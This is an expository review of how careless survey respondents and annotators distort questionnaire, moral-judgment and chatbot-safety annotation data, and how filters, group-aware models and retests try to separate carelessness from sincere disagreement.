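If the two consensus items really are related, random clicks at a rate of 10% pull their correlation toward 0.60, which raises a weaker correlation and lowers a stronger one. Between related polarized items, random clicks always pull the correlation toward zero. These effects may explain why carelessness sometimes weakens relationships and sometimes inflates them in the research that Bowling and colleagues review.

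For a polarized pair with a true correlation of 0.50, random clicking lowers it to 0.47 and straight-lining raises it to 0.53. Simulations that added both kinds of answer to questionnaire data found the same tendencies. *A little garbage in, lots of garbage out* (Arias, Garrido and colleagues, 2020) cites this research for the finding that straight-lining distorts the data more than random clicking does.

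In *A Simulator of the Degree to Which Random Responding Leads to Biases*, Holtzman and Donnellan (2017) found that random responding inflated the correlation between secure attachment and self-esteem by 0.26, more than formulas based on Huang's work had predicted.

*Inattentive responding can induce spurious associations between task behaviour and symptom measures* (Zorowitz, Solis and colleagues, 2023) shows the mechanism in data from real people. The researchers gave 386 online participants several questionnaires about psychiatric symptoms, then a game in which they learned which of three options paid off most often. Each questionnaire contained one item with an impossible or very unlikely answer, and the 22% of participants who gave at least one such answer were flagged. On a measure of hypomania, a state of abnormally high energy and mood, the flagged participants averaged 10.2 and the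 others 3.9. Removing the flagged participants cut the share above the clinical threshold from 13% to 4%, close to the 5% expected in the general population. On a measure of worry, a much more common complaint, the share barely changed, from 7.3% to 7.0%.

Careless people also tend to play the game badly, so rare symptoms can seem correlated with poor learning. In a simulation with 15% careless participants, the correlation between symptoms and accuracy was −0.31 for a rare symptom and −0.01 for a common one. Removing the participants who failed the questionnaire checks eliminated the false correlations in the real data. Removing those who played badly worked less well, since only 7% of participants had performed no better than chance. Zorowitz and colleagues also found that a larger sample makes a false correlation more likely to reach statistical significance.

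The same thing can happen with moral views that few people hold. If a benchmark tested whether simulated people combine opinions the way real people do, a model that simulated only attentive respondents would not reproduce the false link between excusing cruelty to animals and excusing theft from a blind person. The evaluator might then conclude that the model had missed part of human morality.

### One attitude that looks like two

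Psychologists often word half of a scale's items in the opposite direction, so that a person who agrees with "bold" should disagree with "timid." A straight-liner gives the same answer to both. Suppose that attentive people's answers to each item average at the midpoint with a variance of 1, and that their answers correlate at 0.8 for two adjectives with the same meaning and at −0.8 for two opposites. If 10% of respondents straight-line, the first correlation rises to 0.84 and the second weakens to −0.47, which makes the positive and negative items look like measures of two loosely related traits.

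Arias and colleagues looked for this effect in samples of 725 and 405 Americans from Prolific. People in the larger sample rated themselves on opposite adjectives for extroversion, conscientiousness and emotional stability. Those in the smaller sample answered a scale of optimism, which some psychologists consider a separate trait from pessimism because the positive and negative items fit a two-trait model better. A statistical model identified between 4.4% and 10% of respondents as careless, depending on the scale and sample. Every one-trait model fitted unacceptably badly until these respondents were removed. All the models then fitted, and the extra factors for positive and negative wording almost vanished.

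The statistical model identified people whose answers to opposite items were inconsistent. Such answers make a one-trait model fit badly, so removing these people was bound to improve the fit. Some of them may have been sincere, since a person who is bold with friends and timid with strangers might reasonably call both words accurate. The study still shows that a small minority can produce the whole apparent second dimension, whether or not everyone in that minority was careless.

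Ertuna, Kaya-Uyanik and Gençaslan (2026), in *More than just noise*, avoided most of this circularity by adding an item that told respondents to select "Neutral." They gave 1,112 Turkish university students a paper questionnaire containing this item and 36 statements about sustainable development. On the added item, 126 students (11%) chose something other than "Neutral," and 122 of them chose "Agree" or "Strongly agree."

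This imbalance is strong evidence against random clicking as the main cause of the failures. Random clicks would have landed about equally often on the agree and disagree sides, but only four students chose a disagree option. So perhaps eight of the 126 failures came from random clicking, and perhaps a couple more random clickers passed by choosing "Neutral" by luck. The check cannot catch people who always choose the midpoint, because the midpoint was the correct answer. It therefore shows that a tendency to agree was common among the students it caught, but not that it was common among all careless students.

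Removing the 126 students had modest effects. A standard measure of how well the expected three-part structure fits the data rose from 0.897 to 0.910. This crosses the conventional threshold of 0.90, so a researcher who applied the threshold strictly would reject the model before screening and accept it afterward. Internal consistency, which measures how closely answers to a set of items agree, rose from 0.70 to 0.77 for the economic items and from 0.78 to 0.84 for the environmental items. It stayed essentially the same for the social items, none of which had reversed wording.

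The average total score changed by only a quarter of a point on a scale from 36 to 180, because the errors mostly canceled out. Students who agree with everything score too high on positive statements and too low on reversed ones. The average on individual reversed items changed by up to 0.15 points, which means the flagged students differed from the others by about 1.3 points on a five-point scale. These errors don't cancel out when a benchmark compares a model with humans question by question, so its human data can contain sizable errors even if the scale's overall average is accurate.

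The effect of screening also depends on which students are removed. Ertuna and colleagues repeated their analysis after also removing students with very long runs of identical answers or very inconsistent ones, which brought the total flagged to 155. The original screen had raised the correlation between sustainability scores and a measure of social responsibility from 0.35 to 0.38, but with the wider screen it stayed close to 0.35. Some of the 29 added students may have given unusual but sincere answers, though it is impossible to tell from the data how many.

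### A false link in moral data

In *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, Jansson and Strimling (2025) asked Americans on Amazon Mechanical Turk, which pays people for small online tasks, to rate nine moral and political positions from −100 to 100 and then rate them again about a week later. Before the second rating, some participants read arguments based on care and fairness, others read arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, and a control group read none. All participants then completed the questionnaire with the items about math ability and doing good.

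The researchers excluded anyone who called math ability even slightly relevant to morality, or who did not at least moderately agree that doing good is better than doing bad. Someone answering at random would have a one in nine chance of passing both checks. The rule reduced the sample from 466 people to 375. Among those who remained, liberals responded only to arguments about care and fairness, while conservatives responded to both kinds.

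When the researchers put the excluded people back, the results for liberals and conservatives were similar. But among participants who had read arguments about care and fairness, placing more weight on loyalty, authority and purity was now associated with a larger change of opinion. In the screened sample, this association had been weak enough to be due to chance. The difference came from the people who called math ability morally relevant. Jansson and Strimling suggest that these people tend to rate everything highly, which most affects scores where other people's ratings are low.

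Their figures show that careless answers can affect some averages much more than others. On a scale from 0 to 5, liberals in the screened sample averaged 3.7 for care and fairness but 1.8 for loyalty, authority and purity. If one liberal in ten answered 4 to everything, the average for care and fairness would rise to 3.73, while the average for the other three values would rise to 2.02. Liberals would then seem to care more about these last three values than they do.

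High questionnaire ratings alone do not explain the new association, because the people who gave them must also have changed their opinions more. They could have done so by choosing high ratings in the second round of moral questions but not in the first. But that should have happened in all three groups, and the researchers report the unexpected association in only one. Each group had about 30 excluded people, so chance may have contributed. The excluded people also answered faster and less consistently than the others, which is better evidence that many of them were careless. A sincere belief that morality requires math would not explain their speed or inconsistency.

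### When identical answers are sincere

A run of identical answers is hard to interpret because it can be sincere. The longest run averaged nine items among the Turkish students who passed the attention check and 15 among those who failed. Long runs are therefore a sign of carelessness, but the two groups overlap considerably. In the Swiss experiment, the careful recruits varied their answers less than the recruits with unusual instructions did. This makes sense for leadership items worded in one direction, since a soldier with an excellent leader may honestly give nearly all of them the top rating.

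Whether a run of identical answers is suspicious depends on the content of the items. Researchers studying a Dutch online panel found that 15% to 40% of people gave identical answers in blocks where those answers could form a plausible set of opinions, but fewer than 2% did so where they could not. Denison and Wiernik recommend asking which patterns a conscientious person could produce. Such a person could give identical answers to every item about positive emotions, though this is unlikely, but identical answers to a personality test that contains opposite statements make no sense. Bowling and colleagues advise researchers to look for runs only across items that measure at least two different things.

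This matters especially for consensus items. Suppose a block contains ten statements in favor of cruelty, 90% of attentive people strongly disagree with each one, and their answers are independent. Then 35% of attentive people will strongly disagree with all ten (0.9 to the tenth power). A filter that deletes straight-liners would remove these people and keep everyone who dissented at least once. This would create spurious disagreement by lowering the majority share on each item from 90% to about 85%, roughly the same drop as if 8% of all answers were random clicks.

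In practice, answers to such statements are probably related, so an even larger number of attentive people would give ten identical answers and the filter would do more damage. Reversing half of the statements largely solves this problem, because someone who opposes cruelty must then use both ends of the scale. A person who still gives the same answer throughout is very likely to be careless. Arias and colleagues chose scales with opposite items for this reason. But careless answers also distort the averages most on reversed items. In the Turkish data, the five items whose averages moved most after screening were all reversed.

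## Annotation data in which careless annotators were identified

People paid to label text can be careless too, and their labels go into many of the datasets that developers use to train and test models. Researchers usually delete the work of annotators they distrust and publish the rest, so outsiders can rarely check how this changed the data. Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Quality and Variation*, considered 22 datasets and found only two they could use. Both still contained everyone's answers and a record of which annotators the creators had marked as spammers, the field's word for careless or dishonest annotators.

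### Two datasets with marked annotators

The first dataset, DICES-350, comes from *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) and was built to capture differing opinions about chatbot safety. It contains 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. A group of 123 Americans judged every conversation, answering questions about harm, bias, misinformation and similar problems with "No" (safe), "Yes" (unsafe) or "Unsure". After the rating was finished, the dataset's creators marked 19 of the 123 raters (15%) as low quality.

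The second dataset is a survey in which 207 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk gave opinions about their working conditions by answering 16 questions on a seven-point scale. The survey's creators marked 40 of the workers (19%) as careless.

Aroyo and colleagues judged which raters were careless by looking for those who had spent suspiciously little time on the task or had given every conversation the same label. The 19 raters they marked could include some who were fast but careful, and the other 104 could include some who were slow but careless. Identical answers are better evidence of carelessness here than in many questionnaires. Experts rated over 40% of the conversations benign and about a fifth extreme, so someone who sincerely found all of them safe must have very unusual standards.

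Fixed answers can create a lot of spurious disagreement in such data. If all 19 marked raters had answered "safe" every time, a conversation that the other 104 unanimously called unsafe would be rated unsafe by 85% of raters in the full data. A conversation that everyone else called safe would be unaffected.

### How the three filters score an annotator

Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters that score each annotator using only the answers. They removed the lowest-scoring annotators, a few more at a time, and compared the results with those from removing annotators at random.

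MACE (Multi-Annotator Competence Estimation) assumes that each item has one true answer. An annotator gives that answer with a probability called their competence. Otherwise they are spamming, and pick an option according to personal habits, such as nearly always choosing "No". MACE's only input is the annotators' answers, so it estimates the true answers, the competences and the habits together, searching for the combination that best explains the data. Annotators whose answers often differ from the estimated true answers get low competence scores.

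CrowdTruth scores each annotator by multiplying two measures of agreement. One compares the annotator's answers with those of each other annotator, and the other compares them with the pooled answers to each item. Disagreement lowers an annotator's score less on items that divide people, and the answers of low-scoring annotators count for less. Since each score depends on the others, CrowdTruth recalculates them all until they stop changing.

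The third filter uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of how much two people agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (a − c)/(1 − c).

Here a is the share of items on which they agree, and c is the share expected by chance, given how often each of them uses each option. If two people agree on 80% of items and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.6. An annotator's score is their average kappa with everyone else.

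### What the filters removed

Fleisig and colleagues first measured how many annotators each filter classified correctly, treating the creators' marks as the truth. Removing nobody classifies 85% of the DICES raters and 81% of the workers correctly. A filter can be more accurate than this only if more than half of the people it removes are marked.

On the worker survey, no filter did this at any setting. On DICES, MACE and average kappa did it only when they removed fewer than 10% of raters, and they did best at about 2–4%, which is at most five people. Even if all five were marked, 14 of the 19 marked raters would remain, and their share of the data would fall only from 15% to 12%. CrowdTruth soon did worse than removing nobody.

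As each of the three filters removed more people, the answers to each item became less varied, with entropy falling fastest under CrowdTruth. Removing random clicks should also lower entropy, so the drop alone doesn't show a fault. A better test is whether the average answer to each item moves toward or away from the average among unmarked annotators. Under every filter it eventually moved away. On the worker survey, the averages changed little until about 5% of people had been removed, and then the error grew. On DICES, the error grew much faster with CrowdTruth than with the other two filters. Fleisig and colleagues therefore recommend removing fewer than 5% of annotators with such methods.

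This over-filtering happens because most annotators marked as careless resembled the others in their filter scores and in how varied their answers were. Once a filter has removed the few obvious cases, it starts removing people who merely disagree with the majority.

### The obvious spammers were less random than other people

The marked annotators who did stand out had unusually low entropy across their answers, meaning they gave nearly the same answer to everything. This pattern was clearest in DICES. MACE gave many of these annotators low scores, but CrowdTruth caught only some of them.

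To see why, Fleisig and colleagues added artificial spammers to both datasets. Some answered at random, and others always gave the dataset's most common answer. The table shows whether each filter classified annotators better than keeping everyone would.

| Filter | Random answers, both datasets | Fixed answers, DICES | Fixed answers, worker survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACE | Yes | Yes, perfectly | No |
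| CrowdTruth | Yes | No | No |
| Average kappa | Yes | No | No |

MACE failed on the worker survey because the same answer is the most popular one on most of its questions. Someone who always gives that answer nearly always matches MACE's estimate of the correct answer, so MACE rates them as highly competent.

Fleisig and colleagues explain the results for the other two filters by saying that a person who always gives the most common answer agrees with others fairly often. This fits CrowdTruth but doesn't fully explain the result for kappa, which subtracts chance agreement and gives a constant annotator a score of exactly zero with anyone whose answers vary. For two constant annotators who chose the same option, the kappa formula becomes zero divided by zero, so kappa's failure may depend on how the software handled such pairs.

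These results are evidence against assuming that careless answers are random, as a correction does when it subtracts the same number of answers from each option. But the evidence that careless people typically give fixed answers is weaker than it looks, because DICES used identical labels as one of its reasons for marking a rater as careless. Some raters with fixed answers were therefore bound to be among the 19.

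The larger group, whose answers looked ordinary, is harder to interpret. These annotators may have been careless only occasionally, or the creators may have wrongly marked them as careless. If their answers to each item are distributed like everyone else's, they also do little harm to a value reference, but Fleisig and colleagues did not check this by comparing the two groups item by item.

### The case for keeping disagreement, and the reply

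A filter that removes dissenting annotators is a serious problem for perspectivists, who hold that disagreement between annotators is information about people and should stay in the data. In *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck*, Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank (2025) argue that annotators legitimately differ in how they weigh accuracy, tone or empathy. A model trained on majority labels, they argue, learns only the majority's priorities and is equally decisive whether people agreed or not. Earlier perspectivists often defended keeping the variation because it makes models more accurate. Xu and colleagues think it is worth preserving even without that benefit, as an end in itself (the German *Selbstzweck*), because it reflects the plurality of human values.

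One example from Xu and colleagues is a pair of chatbot replies to the question of whether a language model would need a body to be sentient. One reply says no, and the other calls the question open. Two annotators preferred different replies, which could happen without either misreading anything. Xu and colleagues also cite research on two large sets of such preferences, in which annotators disagreed on more than 30% of the examples and error alone explained fewer than a quarter of those cases.

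That finding supports keeping most of the disagreement, but a quarter of 30% is still 7.5% of all examples. Errors at that rate could account for much of the apparent dissent on a consensus item.

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, object that many researchers treat all observed label variation as meaningful. They also point out that researchers often reason in a circle, deciding that a task is subjective because its labels vary and then treating the variation as opinion because the task is subjective. Careless clicks could start this reasoning as easily as real differences could.

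Kraus and Kroll want researchers to decide in advance how much disagreement a task should produce. Tasks with one right answer should produce none. Recognizing an object in an unclear image allows some reasonable disagreement, and judging whether a remark is sexist depends on the annotator's own beliefs. They also don't treat high agreement as proof of quality. In one project they describe, researchers worked so hard to make annotators agree about violence on television that *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

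The two sides disagree less than this suggests. Xu and colleagues accept that annotators misread instructions and misclick, and they concede that nobody can yet reliably separate such errors from real variation. The practical disagreement is over what to do until someone can. Keeping every answer seems the better default for contested questions, where wrongly deleting a minority's answers does more harm than keeping a few misclicks. It is much less attractive for questions on which most people agree.

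### Why agreement cannot identify a sincere minority

Suppose 100 people label texts as offensive or not. Eighty share one view, ten share another, and ten click at random. The two sincere groups give opposite labels to 60% of the texts and the same label to the rest.

A minority member agrees with each majority member on 40% of the texts, and a random clicker agrees with anyone on about 50%. Average agreement with all the other annotators is 89% for majority members, 50% for random clickers and 46% for minority members. A filter that removes the ten annotators with the lowest averages would remove mostly minority members, and with enough texts it would remove all ten of them and keep every random clicker.

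On a text that divides the two groups, 11% of sincere annotators hold the minority view. After this filtering, 6% of the remaining labels still match that view, all from people who clicked at random. The dataset would seem to have preserved some dissent even though the filtering had removed every sincere dissenter.

Correcting agreement for chance doesn't help. If both labels are equally common, random clickers have an average kappa of about zero, and annotators in the minority have a slightly negative one. A careless person can also agree with others much more often than either group does. For example, if the majority calls 70% of the texts inoffensive, someone who always clicks "not offensive" agrees with others more than 60% of the time.

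The filter does work when the minority differs on few texts. If the groups disagreed on only 20% of them, minority members would average 79% agreement and the clickers would clearly score lowest. But to use agreement this way, researchers must already know that the sincere groups mostly agree.

The average does not show that minority members agree with each other. In the example, any two of them give the same label to every text, while two random clickers match only half the time. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) use this agreement to group annotators instead of deleting them. They calculate the agreement between each pair, sort annotators into groups with similar patterns of agreement, and train models on each group's labels. In one Nigerian Pidgin dataset, they sorted eleven annotators into three groups.

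Belay and colleagues' method assumes that annotators who agree share a perspective. It has no category for careless annotators, so it might group them together because their agreement with everyone is similarly low, and then count their labels as one of the perspectives. The method bases the number of groups on the smallest number of annotators per text, which depends on how the dataset was made, not on how many perspectives exist. Belay and colleagues report better results than majority voting across 40 datasets, but they judged the models against majority labels, so their results don't show that the models preserved minority views.

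A single set of labels often lacks the information needed to distinguish careless answers from real disagreement. Researchers have tried using annotators' backgrounds, the reasons they gave, and how consistent their answers were across questions.

### Using annotators' backgrounds

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) introduces a model of the same name that changes one assumption in MACE. The model gives each item a separate true label for each group of annotators, such as men and women or people of different ages. Researchers must supply the groups.

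1. For each item i and each group k, nature picks a true label T at random, with every label equally likely.
2. When annotator j labels the item, chance decides whether they are spamming. The probability of spamming is 1 − θ, where θ is the annotator's competence.
3. An annotator who isn't spamming gives the true label of their own group.
4. An annotator who is spamming picks a label according to their personal habits ξ, and may give the right label by luck.

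The probability that an annotator gives label a is therefore

θ × [1 if a = T, otherwise 0] + (1 − θ) × ξ(a).

This is the contamination formula applied to one person. The spamming probability 1 − θ replaces ε, and the habits ξ replace q. A single label replaces the sincere distribution p, so the model assumes that everyone in a group would agree if they all paid attention.

NUTMEG takes only the labels and the annotators' groups as input and infers the rest from them. Suppose four members of the majority group label a text inoffensive and one member of the minority group labels it offensive. MACE has to treat the minority member's label as a sign of spamming. NUTMEG can also treat it as the minority's real view, and rates that explanation as more likely if the annotator's labels on other texts usually fit those of their group. NUTMEG's prior, like MACE's, is that most annotators are either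 very reliable or very unreliable.

Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data, where they knew the truth. They created 150 annotators, about 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority group. Each annotator had their own spamming rate, and the average rate varied between simulations from zero to 25%. They also varied the share of items on which the groups truly disagreed, from none to all. Each of the 500 items had two possible labels and was labeled five times, so the average annotator labeled about 17 items.

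As the groups disagreed more, MACE and four other standard methods increasingly got the minority's labels wrong, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them. NUTMEG was less accurate for the minority than for the majority, mainly because it had less data from the minority. With five randomly chosen annotators, about a third of the items would have had no minority annotator. For those items, NUTMEG has to estimate the minority's label from other items that the majority labeled the same way.

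NUTMEG's estimates of annotators' competence also correlated more strongly with the true values than MACE's did, on average 0.81 compared with 0.58. A researcher who used MACE on such data might conclude that the annotators did poor work when most of them were careful but disagreed with each other.

However, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when they almost always agreed, and underestimated it when they almost always disagreed. More spam made both errors worse. Ivey and colleagues think a few contrary labels are enough to pull an extreme estimate toward the middle. The first error matters more for moral consensus items, because NUTMEG would show nonexistent differences between groups.

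Recovering a small group's view takes many labels per item. In a second simulation, the groups disagreed on 20% of items and the average spamming rate was 10%. When the minority made up 30% of annotators, five labels per item were enough to recover its view 92% of the time, compared with 80% for copying the majority's label. When the minority made up only 10%, even 15 labels per item were not enough to reach 92%.

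The simulations suit NUTMEG because they share its assumptions that attentive members of a group never disagree and that the researchers know which groups matter. Real groups are rarely unanimous on moral questions. If 70% of a group sincerely takes one side and 30% takes the other, NUTMEG has to treat the smaller side's answers as spam whenever it labels an item. It estimates one label per group, not the shares within the group, so it can't directly supply the sincere distribution that distributional pluralism requires. The simulated spammers also clicked at random, whereas the easily recognized ones in DICES gave fixed answers. NUTMEG can represent fixed answers, but it may well share MACE's weakness when the fixed answer is also the most popular one.

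Ivey and colleagues trained classifiers on real data to predict how different groups would rate the politeness and offensiveness of texts. The classifiers predicted politeness ratings better when trained on labels cleaned with NUTMEG than on raw labels, majority labels or labels from MACE, but the differences for offensiveness were not significant. They tested the predictions against raw labels from other annotators, some of whom may have been careless. The politeness result therefore shows that NUTMEG's labels were useful for prediction, but not that the labels it overruled were careless.

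### Asking annotators to explain and reconsider

In *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024), four annotators labeled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could choose more than one label, and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each. At least a month later, the same annotators saw all the labels and explanations, including their own, without names, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if nobody who gave it still accepts their own explanation.

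In one pair, the first sentence is that a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the second is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators answered "neither" because the first sentence gives no maximum price, and all four later accepted this explanation. A third had answered that the first sentence implies the second, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected the explanation. The fourth had chosen "contradicts" and also withdrew it, although two of the other three found the explanation reasonable. Both withdrawn labels count as errors, so the rule gives annotators' later judgments of their own explanations priority over other annotators' judgments.

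The four annotators first gave an average of 1.76 different labels per pair. Removing the errors reduced this to 1.50, and Krippendorff's alpha, a standard measure of agreement, rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. About 15% of the distinct labels were errors by this rule, but much of the disagreement remained. A stricter rule, which keeps an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accept it, raised alpha to 0.69. Part of that increase is automatic, because requiring approval from others tends to remove labels that they didn't choose.

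The other three annotators' approval of the explanations was also a better guide to label errors than the number of people who chose each label, even when that number came from 100 crowd workers. This suggests a way to protect minority answers, because a person can accept that someone else's reason makes sense without sharing their conclusion, and a vote count does not record that.

The method assumes that people recognize their own mistakes and don't change their minds for other reasons. This is more doubtful for moral questions than for sentence pairs. Someone who reads three good arguments against their position may be persuaded, and VariErr would then record a sincere first answer as an error. The method also changes what it measures, because a person who has to write a reason is less likely to click without reading. It can show how much error remains among four trained annotators, but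 not how many people were careless in an ordinary online poll. It is also slow. The two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or roughly 20 minutes per sentence pair for the four annotators combined.

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used these data to estimate where labeling errors come from. They write a label as the sum of the item's true value and three kinds of error:

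label = true value + item difficulty + annotator tendency + situational noise.

An annotator who always calls the same true medical claim false has a stable tendency, while one whose answer changes between sessions, perhaps from tiredness, shows situational noise. Chew and colleagues found evidence of all three kinds in VariErr. They also extend the model to questions whose true answer can differ from person to person, as it does for values.

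Carelessness is hard to classify in their framework. An occasional slip is situational noise, but someone who always clicks "No" has a stable tendency, just as a person with firm convictions does, so stable answers don't prove that an annotator is sincere.

### Looking for answers that do not fit together

Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis (2026), in *Learning to Pay Attention*, looked for inattentive people without using attention checks, groups or explanations. They reasoned that a person's answers to related questions fit together when the person is attentive but not when they are careless. They tested this on nine surveys whose published data still included people who had failed an attention check or given implausible answers.

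The method that worked best overall, a Chow–Liu tree, first measures how well the answer to each question predicts the answer to every other. It then links the questions into a tree, using the strongest connections that join them all without forming a loop. It uses the tree to calculate how probable each person's full set of answers is. People with the least probable sets are the most likely to be inattentive.

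Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis also tried autoencoders, neural networks that compress a person's answers into a few numbers and then reconstruct the answers from those numbers. A large reconstruction error suggests inattention. Detection improved when each training step ignored the 10–15% of people whose answers were hardest to reconstruct, because the network then learned less from careless answers. Ignoring these people could also prevent the network from learning the views of a small sincere group.

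The table gives results for the Chow–Liu tree on six of the surveys. AUC is the chance that the tree ranks a randomly chosen person who failed a check as more suspicious than one who passed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. If n people in a survey failed a check, the last column gives the share of the n most suspicious people who had failed.

| Survey | People who failed a check | AUC | Failures among the most suspicious |
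|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 6 of 308 | 0.88 | 50% |
| Political attitudes | 975 of 2,725 | 0.80 | 69% |
| Moral foundations | 20 of 355 | 0.76 | 15% |
| Beliefs about changing attitudes | 60 of 1,036 | 0.61 | 45% |
| Working on Mechanical Turk | 248 of 2,277 | 0.57 | 21% |
| COVID-19 headlines | 686 of 853 | 0.53 | 80% |

In the moral foundations survey, only three of the 20 most suspicious people had failed the check, so deleting those 20 would have removed 17 people who passed. The 80% in the last row is no better than the result of picking people at random, because 80% of everyone in that row's survey failed at least one check.

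Detection worked best in surveys with several questions about the same trait or attitude. Across the nine surveys, the easier it was to predict people's answers from one another, the better the methods detected inattention (a correlation of 0.69). This correlation is based on only nine surveys, and the quality of the checks varied. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis suspect that some of the weak results reflect poor checks more than poor detection.

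The method has to assume that sincere people with unusual views answer consistently and that careless people do not. Suppose 5% of people answer "yes" to all ten questions on a topic and everyone else answers "no" to all ten. A Chow–Liu tree fitted to these answers captures the link between one "yes" and another, so it gives the all-yes pattern a probability of about 5%. A random clicker who switches back and forth gets a far lower probability and stands out, but a straight-liner who picks "yes" throughout gets the same 5% as the sincere minority. Unless some of the questions are worded in reverse, the method is therefore weakest against fixed answers, the pattern that identified the most recognizable spammers in DICES.

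It also needs enough people with the same unusual view to learn that their answers belong together. Otherwise, someone with rare views can look as improbable as someone who clicked at random. Triantafyllopoulos and Ipeirotis acknowledge that flagged answers can overlap with legitimate minority views, and advise having a person review suspicious cases before removing anyone. The reviewer can see which answers were unexpected but still has to judge whether the respondent meant them.

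## Repeated questions and the reliability of moral answers

Most methods for detecting carelessness use one answer per person to each question. In a retest, researchers ask the same people the same question again to see whether their answers change.

### What a second answer adds

Suppose half of a group says yes to a moral question. The members may hold firm, opposing views, or they may all be torn and answer as if by coin flip. If the same people were asked again, about half would say yes in either case. But about half of the group would change their answers if everyone were torn, compared with none if their views were firm.

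Totals in real surveys can stay nearly the same when a question is repeated. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,058 Americans whether they would accept a vaccine with a 5% risk of death to avoid a flu that kills 10% of patients. At first 45.1% refused, and a few weeks later 44.8% did. These totals do not show whether the same people refused both times.

Let w be the chance that one person's two answers differ, and b the chance that answers from two different people differ. The stable share of the disagreement is then

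1 − w/b.

The reliability of moral answers can be measured by asking the same questions twice and comparing how often people agree with their own earlier answers with how often they agree with a stranger's. The score is 1 for people with firm views and 0 for people who answer by coin flip, who agree with themselves no more often than with a stranger. For yes/no questions, it is essentially the correlation between the two rounds. A score below 1 can reflect wavering, misreadings and real changes of mind as well as careless clicks. A third round helps identify the changes of mind, because someone who has been persuaded should keep the new answer.

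### Sacrificial dilemmas and kidney patients

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren (2022) describes a three-round study with Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, with rounds six to eight days apart. Participants rated whether someone should act in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. Between the first two rounds, 49% of the ratings changed at least slightly, and the retest correlation was 0.66. In 14% of cases the verdict changed, so that a participant who had said the person should act no longer said so, or the reverse.

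Most changes did not persist in the third round, which suggests that few participants were persuaded. But changes caused by random clicks would not persist either. If such clicks land on each side of the scale equally often, a rate of 15%, which is plausible for an online survey, would produce all the changed verdicts. Careless people should do badly on the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers, but scores on it did not predict who changed their ratings. This is weak evidence against random clicks as the explanation.

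*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence because it repeated easy cases as well as hard ones. In up to ten sessions over two weeks, participants from Prolific chose which of two patients should get the only available kidney, based on details such as the years of life each would gain. Each session had 60 cases, including six that appeared in every session with the patients and details in a new order. The smaller of two studies recruited 30 people and analyzed 19. The larger, shown in the table, recruited 82 and analyzed the 52 who gave at least half of the requested answers.

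| Repeated case | Answers for the less popular patient | Answers against the person's own usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy 1 | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| Easy 2 | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| Easy 3 | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| Hard 1 | 36.8% | 14.2% |
| Hard 2 | 47.1% | 13.6% |
| Hard 3 | 28.1% | 12.1% |

On the easy cases, which are consensus items, people went against their own usual choice about as often as they went against the group. Nearly all the dissent must therefore have come from people who usually agreed with everyone else. A single survey would have recorded a few dissenters on each easy case, but the repeats suggest that hardly anyone consistently disagreed with the group. Both rates were tiny, however, because these participants were unusually careful. Boerstler and colleagues accepted only people with approval ratings of at least 98% on earlier tasks, and dropped every session in which someone failed an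 attention check.

By contrast, on the most evenly split hard case, two people would choose different patients half the time. The average and spread of participants' stability suggest that two answers from the same person would differ about 21% of the time. A little under 60% of the disagreement is therefore stable.

Random clicking explains very little of the remaining inconsistency. A random click goes against a person's usual choice half the time, so the rate of such answers in the easy cases implies that at most about 2% of clicks were random. That would contribute only one percentage point to the 12–14% of answers that went against the usual choice in the hard cases. The response times are evidence against people becoming careless only in hard cases, because answers that went against a person's usual choice took longer on average (11.4 to 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 to 10.0). Stability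 also did not improve when Boerstler and colleagues looked only at slower answers. When asked to confirm each choice, participants went back less than 2% of the time, so slips of the mouse were probably rare too.

The best predictor of instability was how close the decision was. Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and used the weights to score both patients. In the hard cases, people were less stable when the two scores were close (a correlation of 0.43 between stability and the gap in scores), as one would expect if they were torn or indifferent. Their wavering belongs in a human value reference, because a population in which many people are torn is divided, though differently from one with two firm camps. Removing all the unstable disagreement would make people look more certain than they are.

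Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Models from the same person's sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of different people agreed on 73%. The 80% figure understates how consistent people were, because models trained on answers from a fixed rule agreed on only 89% of pairs. About half of the apparent inconsistency therefore came from the modeling.

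### Grading models against people's own consistency

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, used a retest to grade models. An AI interviewer talked with each of 1,052 Americans for about two hours. The participants also answered the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart. A language model then used information about each person to predict answers it had not seen them give. The current version of the study uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 for most of these simulations.

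When asked the same question again, participants gave the same answer 79.5% of the time (the retest rate). Normalized accuracy divides a model's accuracy by this rate, so a score of 1 means that the model predicts people's answers as often as people repeat them. The last column of the table puts each method's accuracy on a scale where 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer and 100% is the retest rate.

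| Prediction based on | Raw accuracy | Normalized accuracy | Progress from common answer to retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
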